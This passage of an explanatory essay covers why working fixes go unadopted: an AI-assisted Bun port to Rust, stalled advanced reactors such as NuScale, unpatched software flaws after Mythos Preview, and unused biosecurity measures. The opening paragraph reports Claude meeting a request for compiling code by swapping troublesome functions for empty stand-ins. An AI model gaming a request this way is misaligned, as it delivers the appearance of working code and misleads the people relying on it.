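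For each file, one copy of Claude translated the code and two others looked for mistakes. The finished program then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. At one point Sumner asked for code that compiled, and Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Like the empty-list sorter, these met the request as written, so he had to change the instructions.

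The port passed every test, but Sumner lists 19 known bugs that it introduced, all since fixed. The new version also fixes 128 older bugs. About 4 per cent of the code is in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust can't fully check how the program uses memory. The team had access to one of the strongest models available but chose Rust and tests over a full proof, probably in part because nobody has written a formal specification of everything Bun should do. For a port, the old program and its tests could largely take the place of a specification.

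The new version also reached users quickly. Anthropic began shipping it in its coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June, about six weeks after the port began, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. A science-only AI could have done nearly all of this work, since translating code requires little knowledge of people. But Bun had thorough tests, a single owner and a product that could deliver the new version to users. A hospital device whose maker has closed may have none of these, and many organisations are slow to install even free fixes.

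## Why do advanced reactor designs go unbuilt?

Hyman Rickover, the captain in charge of building the US Navy's first nuclear submarine, tried to explain in *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (1953) why officials kept hearing conflicting claims about reactors. He wrote that an "academic" reactor is simple, small, cheap and quick to build, but nobody is building it, while a "practical" reactor is being built now, is behind schedule, and is large, heavy, complicated and very expensive.

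His example was fuel. A paper design might assume uranium rods in a simple metal casing that work in water at 600°F and yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat per ton. No such rod had yielded more than 4,000, and eight years of work had not produced a casing that performed really well even at 200°F. Engineers eventually solved the problem, and modern fuel yields more than 60,000 megawatt-days per ton.

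An AI that was good at metallurgy might have saved many of those years, because Rickover was mostly describing the gap between design and testing. But some designs go unbuilt even after years of engineering and a full safety review. The American company NuScale Power is the clearest documented example.

### NuScale and the Utah project

NuScale, which started in 2007, makes a small modular reactor. Such reactors produce up to about 300 megawatts (MW), compared with around 1,000 MW for a large reactor, and their main parts come from a factory. Each NuScale module is a tall steel vessel that contains the uranium core and the steam generators. Water heated by the core rises, gives up its heat to the steam generators and sinks again, so the reactor needs no pumps to circulate it. The modules stand in a pool. If the plant loses power, they shut down and the pool absorbs the remaining heat without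 anyone having to act.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve reactors in the United States. NuScale spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of work on its first application, according to a company announcement on Business Wire. The application had more than 12,000 pages, and NuScale supplied another 2 million pages for audits. Some of the money paid for engineering that a buyer would have wanted anyway, so the $500 million overstates the cost of regulation.

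NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* and World Nuclear News' *Uprated NuScale SMR design gets US approval* give most of the licensing dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | The NRC receives the application for a plant with twelve 50 MW modules |
| August 2020 | The NRC finishes its safety review |
| January 2023 | The NRC certifies the design, and NuScale applies again with 77 MW modules |
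| November 2023 | NuScale and its first customer cancel their project |
| May 2025 | The NRC approves the 77 MW module |

Of the six years before certification, the NRC spent more than two turning its decision into a formal regulation after the safety review. This delay probably did little harm, because a customer could already use a separate design approval in its own licence application. NRC's *Design Certification* dates that approval to September 2020.

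The first customer was Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems (UAMPS), which supplies electricity to community-owned utilities in six states. It planned a plant with six of the 77 MW modules at Idaho National Laboratory. POWER's *Novel UAMPS-NuScale SMR Nuclear Project Gains Participant Approval* (2023) reports that the target price of the plant's electricity rose from $58 per megawatt-hour in 2020 dollars to $89 in 2022 dollars, and that the total cost reached $9.24 billion. After general inflation, the price rise was about a third. But the $89 also assumed large subsidies, including a tax break that Schlissel (2023), in *Eye-popping new cost estimates released for NuScale small modular reactor*, put at about $30 per megawatt-hour. Schlissel works for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, which argues against small reactors, but POWER gives the same figure for the tax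 break.

NuScale Power's *NuScale Reaches Key Milestone* blames inflation, and says that prices for steel piping and plate had risen by more than 50 per cent since 2020. Interest rates had risen too, which matters a great deal for a plant that costs billions to build and relatively little to run. If a utility borrows an amount K at interest rate r and repays it over n years, then:

yearly repayment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

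Suppose the Utah plant had cost its owners $5.1 billion, the estimate after all subsidies, and they repaid it over 40 years. Six modules running 95 per cent of the time would produce about 3.8 million megawatt-hours a year. Raising the interest rate from 4 to 6 per cent, with no change to the reactor, would increase the repayments from $67 to $88 per megawatt-hour, excluding fuel and staff.

Of the 27 existing customers, 26 voted to continue at the new price. However, they had signed up for only 120 of the plant's 462 MW, or 26 per cent, and the new agreement required 80 per cent. They had reserved only slightly more before the vote, so the project was short of buyers even before the price rise became official. According to UAMPS's *Carbon Free Power Project*, the two sides ended the project for lack of subscribers in November 2023, two months before the application for a construction and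 operating licence was due to be completed.

The Utah project stopped at scale-up because too few utilities would commit to paying for it. When it stopped, the NRC had certified only the 50 MW module, not the larger one Utah wanted, but it approved the larger one in May 2025, before construction had been due to start in 2026. Slow licensing may still have hurt the project indirectly. If NuScale had been ready to build in 2019, its customer could have bought steel and borrowed money before both became more expensive.

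Three years after the cancellation, NuScale had an approved product but no firm American order. Its partner ENTRA1 Energy reached an agreement with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, to deploy up to 6,000 MW, but NuScale Power (2026) calls the agreement nonbinding and in November 2026 still described the talks as a "dialogue". A Romanian project is further along. Shareholders of the country's state-controlled nuclear company have approved the next phase of a six-module plant at a former coal site (NuScale Power, 2026).

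Benzinga's *NuScale Power Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives the company's quarterly revenue as $0.3 million and its cash and investments as $1.9 billion. Investors evidently think the reactors will sell. NuScale has also ordered the first major component of a module from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan without waiting for a customer, which makes that component the first part of the design to become practical by Rickover's definition.

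### Fuel that only Russia sold

Some advanced designs need fuel that nobody nearby can supply. TerraPower is building Natrium, a 345 MW reactor cooled by liquid sodium instead of water, in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Ordinary reactor fuel contains up to 5 per cent uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. Natrium needs high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 per cent. The higher concentration lets a reactor be smaller or run longer between refuellings.

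When TerraPower planned the plant, the only commercial supplier of HALEU was a Russian state company. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that December TerraPower delayed the plant's start by at least two years. The American company Centrus had produced about 900 kg of HALEU by mid-2025, but a reactor like Natrium needs many tonnes.

Engineers have known how to enrich uranium to this level for decades. But enrichment companies wanted orders before they built expensive new plants, and utilities didn't want to order reactors that might have no fuel. A science-only AI could design a better centrifuge, but someone would still have to get one side to commit first, or persuade a government to guarantee the purchases. The US government has helped by paying for production and promising some developers fuel from its own stocks.

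### The first plant and the eleventh

The Vogtle plant in Georgia had ordinary fuel, an approved design, a licence and a customer. Its owners began building two large Westinghouse AP1000 reactors in 2013. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion, up from an original estimate of about $14 billion. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Two more AP1000s in South Carolina never opened, though their owners spent about $9 billion on them.

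American companies had started almost no new reactors in three decades, so suppliers and building crews were learning as they went. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when construction began, and contractors had to redo some of the work. The AP1000 was also supposed to save time with factory-made sections, but many arrived late or with defects. The Vogtle project survived because the utility could charge its customers for much of the cost and had about $12 billion in federal loan guarantees. The small towns in UAMPS had nothing comparable. NRECA's *NuScale Power Ends Small Modular Reactor (SMR) Project* (2023), an advisory for rural electricity cooperatives, puts the planned UAMPS plant at about $20,000 per kilowatt, which is at least as expensive as Vogtle.

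A second plant should cost less than the first, because the design is complete and the workers have done it before. Suppose the first plant costs $5 billion and the cost falls by 10 per cent every time the number of plants doubles. Then:

cost of plant number n = $5 billion × 0.9^(log₂ n)

The second plant costs $4.5 billion, the fourth $4.05 billion and the eighth about $3.6 billion. If buyers can get the same electricity elsewhere for the equivalent of $3.5 billion, the eleventh plant is the first to be cheaper than the alternative. The first ten buyers together pay about $5 billion more than they would have paid elsewhere, so each would prefer to wait and buy the eleventh.

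This is why reactor companies want an order book, a list of committed buyers long enough to justify a factory and spread the early losses. Published forecasts can hide the problem. NLR, a US government energy laboratory, estimates costs for the plants built after the first demonstrations, so its estimates are of little help to whoever pays for the demonstrations.

### Faster licences and four small reactors

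US nuclear policy changed a great deal in 2024 and 2025. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to lower the hourly fees it charges advanced reactor developers. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power, one of which gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor.

Reviews were already getting faster. Utility Dive reports that the NRC spent more than three and a half years reviewing NuScale's first design and less than two years reviewing the second, which it accepted for review in 2023. The second design was similar to the first, and NRC staff had written down what they learned, including that it helps to agree on a list of the hardest issues and concentrate on those.

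In March 2026 the NRC gave TerraPower a construction permit for Natrium. TVA later received one for a 300 MW GE Vernova Hitachi reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after a 14-month review (NRC, 2026). But TVA has not announced when it will start building, according to T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*. Both plants will also need an operating licence.

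Another of the orders told the Department of Energy to get at least three new test reactors to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Four made it, with dates from POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026):

| Company and reactor | Criticality | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Antares, Mark-0 | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | 18 June | Utah |
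| Deployable Energy, Unity | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo Atomics, Critical Test Reactor | 4 July, 12:20 a.m. | Idaho National Laboratory |

Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, partly because the test reactors ran at "zero power", producing so little heat that they didn't need a working power plant around them. Only Valar had gone further by the deadline. *The Race to Criticality* (genathekernel, 2026) reports that Valar used its reactor to power a single Nvidia chip on 1 July. The Department of Energy authorised these tests, so the companies didn't need an NRC licence, but Aalo will need one before it can sell commercial reactors.

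Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that the tests are still valuable, because nuclear developers have often skipped them. When the first real trial of a design is also the first commercial plant, engineers discover every mistake when it is most expensive to fix. Small test reactors let them find the kind of problem Rickover described while it is still cheap to fix. These reactors don't supply a customer or show what a full-size plant will cost.

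A few technology companies could act as the first ten buyers of a reactor design by ordering many identical reactors for their data centres. They want large amounts of steady power, have plenty of money and may pay extra to get electricity soon. NuScale's chief executive has said that its 77 MW module suits data centres better than its earlier module, and Aalo designed its commercial plant for them. But the companies can also buy gas turbines, which are easier to finance and don't need a nuclear regulator's approval.

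Governments are sharing the early costs too. The Western Journal's *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer* (2026) reports awards of up to $400 million each for TVA and Holtec, which plans two small reactors in Michigan. Patteson's *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline* (2026) reports that the administration also plans $17.5 billion in loans for ten large reactors. The two reactors at Vogtle cost about twice that, so most of the money for the ten would have to come from elsewhere.

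### Countries that built quickly

The fastest builders mostly used designs that were not especially new:

| Reactor | Type | Construction began | First power to the grid | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravelines 1, France | Standard water-cooled | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
| Hanbit 3, South Korea | Adapted from an American design | 1989 | 1994 | 5 |
| Fuqing 5, China | First of an improved water-cooled model | 2015 | 2020 | 5.5 |
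| Shidaowan, China | New gas-cooled design | 2012 | 2021 | 9 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | First AP1000 in the country to start up | 2013 | 2023 | 10 |
| Flamanville 3, France | First of a new model in France | 2007 | 2024 | 17 |

France had its own gas-cooled reactor design in the 1960s but gave it up for an American one that used ordinary water. After the oil shock of 1973, the government committed to building these reactors in large numbers. One state-owned utility ordered them from one main supplier, mostly in long series of almost identical units. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under a tenth to about three-quarters by 1990.

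French reactors became more expensive to build as the country's nuclear programme went on. Arnulf Grubler, who studies how energy technologies spread, found in 2010 that costs per kilowatt had risen steeply. Official figures published two years later showed a smaller rise, roughly a doubling from the earliest plants to the most expensive late ones. Costs were steadier among reactors of the same model, which suggests that design changes offset much of the savings from builders' experience.

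South Korea kept building one family of designs for decades. Jessica Lovering and colleagues calculated in 2016 that the country's costs per kilowatt had fallen by about half since its first reactors. Critics replied that the figures came from the industry without an independent audit and that the comparison left out interest during construction. But interest adds more to the cost when construction is slow, and South Korea generally built quickly.

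China's state-owned companies can get cheap loans and guaranteed customers, so their projects best show how much trouble a new design causes by itself. The gas-cooled plant at Shidaowan still took nine years to produce electricity and another two to enter commercial operation. Its fuel consists of thousands of balls containing tiny coated grains of uranium, and companies had to develop many of the plant's parts specially. China also began building a small water-cooled reactor, Linglong One, in 2021 and planned to have it in service in 2026. Five years would be good for a first plant, but China needs about as long to build an ordinary reactor many times as powerful. IEEFA's *SMRs* looked at the four small reactors then operating or under construction worldwide and found that long delays and rising costs were still normal.

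### What a better reactor would change

A designer can avoid some of these obstacles. NuScale's reactor uses fuel with ordinary enrichment, so it doesn't depend on a single supplier that a war in Europe could cut off. Passive safety, which relies on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps and emergency generators, leaves less equipment to buy and inspect. It worked at Shidaowan in 2023, when engineers switched off the cooling while both reactors were running and the reactors cooled down naturally. Regulators may allow passively safe plants closer to towns or to factories that need heat.

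Factory production could help more, but its savings must first make up for the higher cost per kilowatt of small plants. As a rule of thumb, the cost of an industrial plant rises with about the 0.6 power of its size, so a 462 MW plant would cost roughly 40 per cent more per kilowatt than an AP1000 of about 1,100 MW. Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* quotes a claim that NuScale's design needs 80 per cent less construction work on site than a traditional plant. Even if that is true, the electricity may not be cheap, because a factory that makes only six modules has to recover its whole cost from those six. Solar panels became cheap partly because manufacturers could sell them by the million, many to households.

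Improving the design also adds review time. Raising the output of each NuScale module from 50 to 77 MW could in principle lower the cost per kilowatt by about a third, but the new version needed another 22 months of review. An AI that produced a better reactor every month would add to these delays unless its owners chose one version and stopped changing it. AI could help with the licence application, which is mostly technical analysis, and NuScale already uses AI tools in its engineering work.

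Better engineering could also remove the need for an order book by making a reactor so cheap that even the first buyer saves money. Nobody has come close to this, and a buyer would have good reason to doubt the cost estimate until someone had built the plant. No design can lower interest rates, and a science-only AI would do little to convince dozens of town councils to sign a 40-year contract.

It would be more useful to an owner who needs one reactor for its own site and can pay cash. Such an owner would still need permission and fuel, and would pay the full cost of building the first one, but it wouldn't have to wait for ten other buyers. The 2026 test reactors suggest that when a government wants a small reactor quickly, a company can go from bare ground to a chain reaction in less than a year.

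## Why do known security fixes go unused?

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a free patch (an update that repairs a program) for a serious flaw in Windows. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool, apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency, for exploiting the flaw. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers used the tool to release WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry spread between unpatched computers without anyone clicking on anything, and reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries.

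WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health service's own IT body had told trusts in March and April to install the patch. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, and the patch worked on Windows 7. WannaCry was already widely known when another attack, NotPetya, used the same flaw on 27 June. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, although it could also reach patched machines by stealing passwords.

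The patch needed no clinical trial, licence or factory. It had passed every stage except uptake.

### Forty-three days

Organisations have become slower to patch flaws since then, at least by one measure. Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and the 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting software flaws has become the most common way for attackers to break in, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws it knows attackers are using. According to SecurityWeek (2026), the median time to patch one of these fully rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully patched only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent a year earlier.

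The median organisation also had 50 per cent more of these flaws to deal with, so the drop need not mean growing negligence. If it had 100 the year before and fixed 38, it now had 150 and fixed 39. On this rough calculation, organisations fixed about as many flaws as before while the total grew. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares a similar pattern to an economy in which prices rise and output stands still.

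Attackers work much faster than defenders. In June 2026, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reported that an Anthropic model had turned recently disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat cites a figure that attackers start, on average, seven days before defenders know a flaw exists. A patch can't prevent those first attacks, but it can stop the far larger number that follow once the method becomes widely known.

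A patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, because they can compare the new version of the program with the old one. Unlike an unused vaccine, a patch that nobody installs can therefore leave people worse off than before its release.

Defenders don't have to fix everything quickly. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued by mid-November 2026, only about 200, or one in 500, were on CISA's list of flaws under attack, though some attacks go unnoticed. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to concentrate on the most dangerous flaws and let the rest wait. The deadline for the worst is three days, down from an average of two to three weeks. When CISA examined one agency's flaws, 1 per cent needed a fix within three days and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next routine update, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive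 focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline.

### Mythos Preview finds more than people can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered the model only to selected companies and open-source groups, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before others had similar models. Much of the internet depends on open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse, and the maintainers who look after it are often volunteers.

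For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a security flaw. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and wrote a report. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a serious 27-year-old flaw.

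At the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws. David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, interviewed that week, said finding flaws had never been the problem: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix." The search had run for only a few weeks, so the low figure proved little by itself. The later counts for open-source software are more informative. Those for May come from The Decoder (2026) and those for November from a dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026):

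| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

About 87 per cent of the possible flaws in the November count had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check. For the others, a security firm first had to reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write it up. Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits the pace. Of the 6,009 flaws that the firms had confirmed, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route.

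Maintainers can't keep up with reports, which is one reason to hold some back. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May says that some maintainers had asked for reports to come more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, rose from about nine a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

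Funding went mainly to finding flaws. At its launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would shift its support towards fixing flaws and getting the repaired software to users.

### How good were the reports?

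Critics dispute both the number of flaws and their importance. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. In November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, could find only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, compared with 629 on the dashboard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419.

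Claude's severity ratings are also in doubt. Carlini and colleagues found that their expert reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that maintainers had also rated. Claude put 91.5 per cent of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3 per cent there. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 of the reports he had received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. The outside firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even when it falls outside what the program is supposed to protect against, so their 94 per cent success rate and Stenberg's finding can both be accurate.

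The backlog of important flaws is therefore smaller than 37,966. But maintainers still have to spend time reading duplicates and exaggerated reports before they can reject them. Better technical judgement would help, and a science-only AI could supply it by checking whether a flaw is reachable, searching for earlier reports and attaching a tested patch.

It would help less where nobody is available to accept the patch. Some important open-source projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, or none. Hellekson says, "There's no one you can call." IBM and Red Hat have responded with Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to produce and distribute checked patches. The security company Chainguard offers to act as a maintainer of last resort.

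### Where repair kept up

Some maintainers fixed flaws very quickly. When Trail of Bits reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a popular tool for web programs, its maintainers wrote and released eight fixes within hours (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the customers fixing their own code, for which they did not need a volunteer's agreement.

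Microsoft increased its output even more. According to Hackaday, it shipped about 100 security fixes a month in 2025, nearly 1,100 in November 2026, and more than 5,100 over the year to that point. A company with its own code and staff, and a reputation to protect, can evidently fix flaws about as fast as AI finds them. Windows users receive the fixes bundled into one update, so a tenfold increase in fixes doesn't necessarily require ten times as many installations, but each update contains more changes for cautious customers to test.

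After developers fix a flaw, the fix still has to reach users. In mid-October 2026, developers fixed a serious flaw in Linux that an attacker could exploit remotely. Most people get Linux from a distributor, which adapts and tests the code. An earlier November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that two of the largest distributors still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. Their customers could begin their own testing only after that date. The 629 flaws marked as patched on Anthropic's dashboard have likewise been fixed in the original code, but this doesn't guarantee that many users have installed the fixes.

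Some devices never get the security fix. A hospital usually can't alter the software in a scanner without the manufacturer's approval, and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates or gone out of business. A cheap router may have no way to receive an update, or its owner may not know it needs one. If a device can't be updated, the only remedies are to isolate it from the network or replace it, and a new scanner can cost more than a million dollars.

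### Biosecurity fixes that wait on the shelf

Biosecurity also has fixes that work at least partly but that few people use. Three of the best known would restrict access to the DNA of dangerous viruses, clean shared air, and protect health workers during an outbreak.

Companies that print custom DNA for laboratories can compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms, and check who the customer is before shipping anything suspicious. Screening software is free from at least two nonprofit groups, so the main expense is paying experts to examine the orders it flags. Members of an industry association that promises to screen orders say they account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity for making genes.

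The evidence that screening works is mixed. In 2023 a team led by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. Selling them was legal. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, showed that AI could redesign toxins so that several screening programs missed them. They worked with the programs' developers on a patch, and the patched programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to be harmful. Repairing this technical weakness took months, but getting every seller to run a good program and act on its warnings is harder.

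At the start of 2026, no American law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Under a 2024 federal policy, scientists with government grants were to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to make screening compulsory. The European Commission had proposed a similar requirement in December 2025, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and member states. Britain's screening guidance is voluntary.

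Far-UVC is ultraviolet light at a wavelength of around 222 nanometres. It damages viruses and bacteria but hardly penetrates living skin or the surface of the eye, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In 2022, researchers continuously released bacteria into the air of a room-sized chamber at the University of Leeds, and five lamps reduced the number of live bacteria by about 98 per cent within minutes. Nobody has shown an equally large drop in illness. The nearest evidence comes from older ultraviolet lamps that shine above people's heads. During a measles epidemic in Philadelphia in 1941, they cut the share of susceptible schoolchildren who were infected from about half to about an eighth. Later school trials found much smaller effects, probably because the children also met outside the classroom.

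Very few buildings have far-UVC lamps. A lamp costs from several hundred to a few thousand dollars, and a classroom may need more than one. American law treats the lamps as pest-control devices, so makers can sell them without first proving to a regulator that the lamps work. This makes it hard for a buyer to tell a good lamp from a useless one. The lamps also produce some ozone, so they need reasonable ventilation.

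Ventilation has better evidence from ordinary use. In 2022 Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared COVID-19 cases across 10,441 classrooms in the Marche region of Italy. Classrooms with mechanical ventilation had at least 74 per cent less transmission, though schools with ventilation may have differed in other ways. Only 316 of the classrooms, or 3 per cent, had mechanical ventilation. An American team estimated in 2015 that doubling the flow of fresh air in offices that already have a ventilation system would cost less than $40 per person a year. ASHRAE, the engineering society whose standards underlie many building codes, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but it is binding only where a government or building owner adopts it.

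Reusable respirators are rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. They cost roughly $20 to $40 and can last for years, while hospitals throw away disposable N95 masks by the thousand. Many of their filters stop over 99.9 per cent of particles, compared with 95 per cent for an N95. When a hospital network in Pittsburgh switched to them in 2020, it estimated that they cost at most a tenth as much per month as disinfecting and reusing disposables. Yet only a few American hospitals used them routinely before the pandemic. Staff are harder to understand when wearing them, and somebody has to clean and store them. Employers must provide approved respirators where workers need them, but either kind satisfies the law. In July 2025 the US workplace safety agency proposed dropping the medical check for workers who wear disposables while keeping it for reusable masks, which would make disposables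 slightly easier to choose.

### A good purchase that nobody makes

Suppose a café could spend $2,000 a year on far-UVC lamps and better ventilation and prevent $6,000 worth of illness. Of that, $1,000 is sick leave among the café's staff. The other $5,000 is illness among customers and the people they would have infected at home.

| | Benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | $1,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
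| Everyone, including the owner | $6,000 | $2,000 | +$4,000 |

The owner declines, as does every other owner in the same position, even though each café would be worth $4,000 a year to the town. A subsidy of a little over $1,000 would change the decision. If the owner thinks there is only an even chance that the lamps work, the expected private benefit drops to $500 and the subsidy has to exceed $1,500. The purchase is still worthwhile for the town, because the expected benefit is $3,000 and the cost is $2,000. Better evidence that the lamps work would therefore reduce the subsidy needed, but owners would still need one.

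Economists call the $5,000 a positive externality, a benefit to people outside the purchase. All these cases involve such a benefit, which is the reverse of the harm that buggy software does to its users. Patching a computer helps protect others, because an unpatched computer can spread an attack to them. A respirator protects a nurse's patients as well as the nurse, mostly in a pandemic that may not come for decades.

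A DNA company that screens its orders has to pay experts, delay some orders and perhaps lose customers to a cheaper rival, while the benefit of preventing an epidemic goes to the whole world. Partial coverage is also worth less for screening than for cleaning indoor air. A café that cleans its air protects its customers whatever the café next door does, but even if companies with 80 per cent of the DNA market screen perfectly, a determined buyer can try the rest. The last few sellers to start screening therefore matter most, and they have the least reason to do it voluntarily.

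Science could shrink this problem by making a fix cheaper. If the lamps and ventilation cost $900 a year, the owner would buy them without a subsidy. A science-only AI might well bring the cost down that far, or design a mask that people could talk through. But DNA screening software is already free, and the remaining costs of screening are mostly staff time and lost sales.

### Other reasons to wait

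An update can break a working system. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone operations. A hospital can reduce this risk by testing updates before installing them, but its computers remain exposed to the flaws the updates fix until testing is finished.

Because the benefits of a fix are mostly invisible, managers can wrongly learn from experience that skipping updates is safer. Suppose one update in 100 breaks something, at a cost of $20,000, and skipping an update carries a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 million attack. Installing an update then costs $200 on average and skipping it costs $1,000, so the manager should install it. But over 50 updates, a manager who installs every one has about a 39 per cent chance of causing at least one breakdown, while one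 who skips them all has only about a 5 per cent chance of suffering an attack.

It is often unclear who is responsible for a fix. In a large organisation, one team finds the flaw, another runs the machine and a third has to approve the downtime. Analysts quoted in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* recommend deciding in advance who owns each task. They expect smaller organisations to struggle with short deadlines because they lack the staff. Responsibility for indoor air is similarly divided. The landlord usually owns the ventilation system, the tenant's employees fall ill and the local health department has no say over either.

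Perfect fixes would remove only one of these obstacles, the fear that an update will cause a breakdown. If an AI could prove that an update changes nothing except the flaw, there would be much less reason to test it, at least for software with a good specification.

### What made people adopt fixes

Automatic updates worked because users no longer had to approve each one. Google's Chrome browser installs new versions in the background. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich found that 97 per cent of Chrome users had the latest version within three weeks of its release, compared with 85 per cent for Firefox, whose users were asked first, and 53 per cent for Apple's Safari. Chrome's approach required a company with a direct connection to every copy of its product, and updates reliable enough that people left the feature on. Automatic updating is much harder at a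 power station, where restarting a computer may mean stopping a turbine.

Insurers got companies to adopt multi-factor authentication by increasing the companies' own benefit from it. The technology, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password, had been available for decades. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that didn't use it, and companies that had put it off installed it within months so they could renew their policies. Insurers acted only after losing a great deal of money, and they chose a measure they could check with a questionnaire. They have less reason to demand a fix whose benefits go to people they don't insure.

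Legal deadlines have had a measurable effect too. Since 2021 CISA has set deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws in its catalogue. Bitsight, which rates organisations' security from the outside, found in 2024 that the agencies were 56 per cent more likely than other organisations to meet them. According to CyberScoop, agencies have 180 days to prepare for the new three-day rule, so its effect won't be clear before 2027. From December 2027 the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require most makers of connected products to supply security updates for at least five years, unless people normally use the product for less time. That should reduce the number of new devices that nobody can repair, but it won't cover most of those already on hospital wards.

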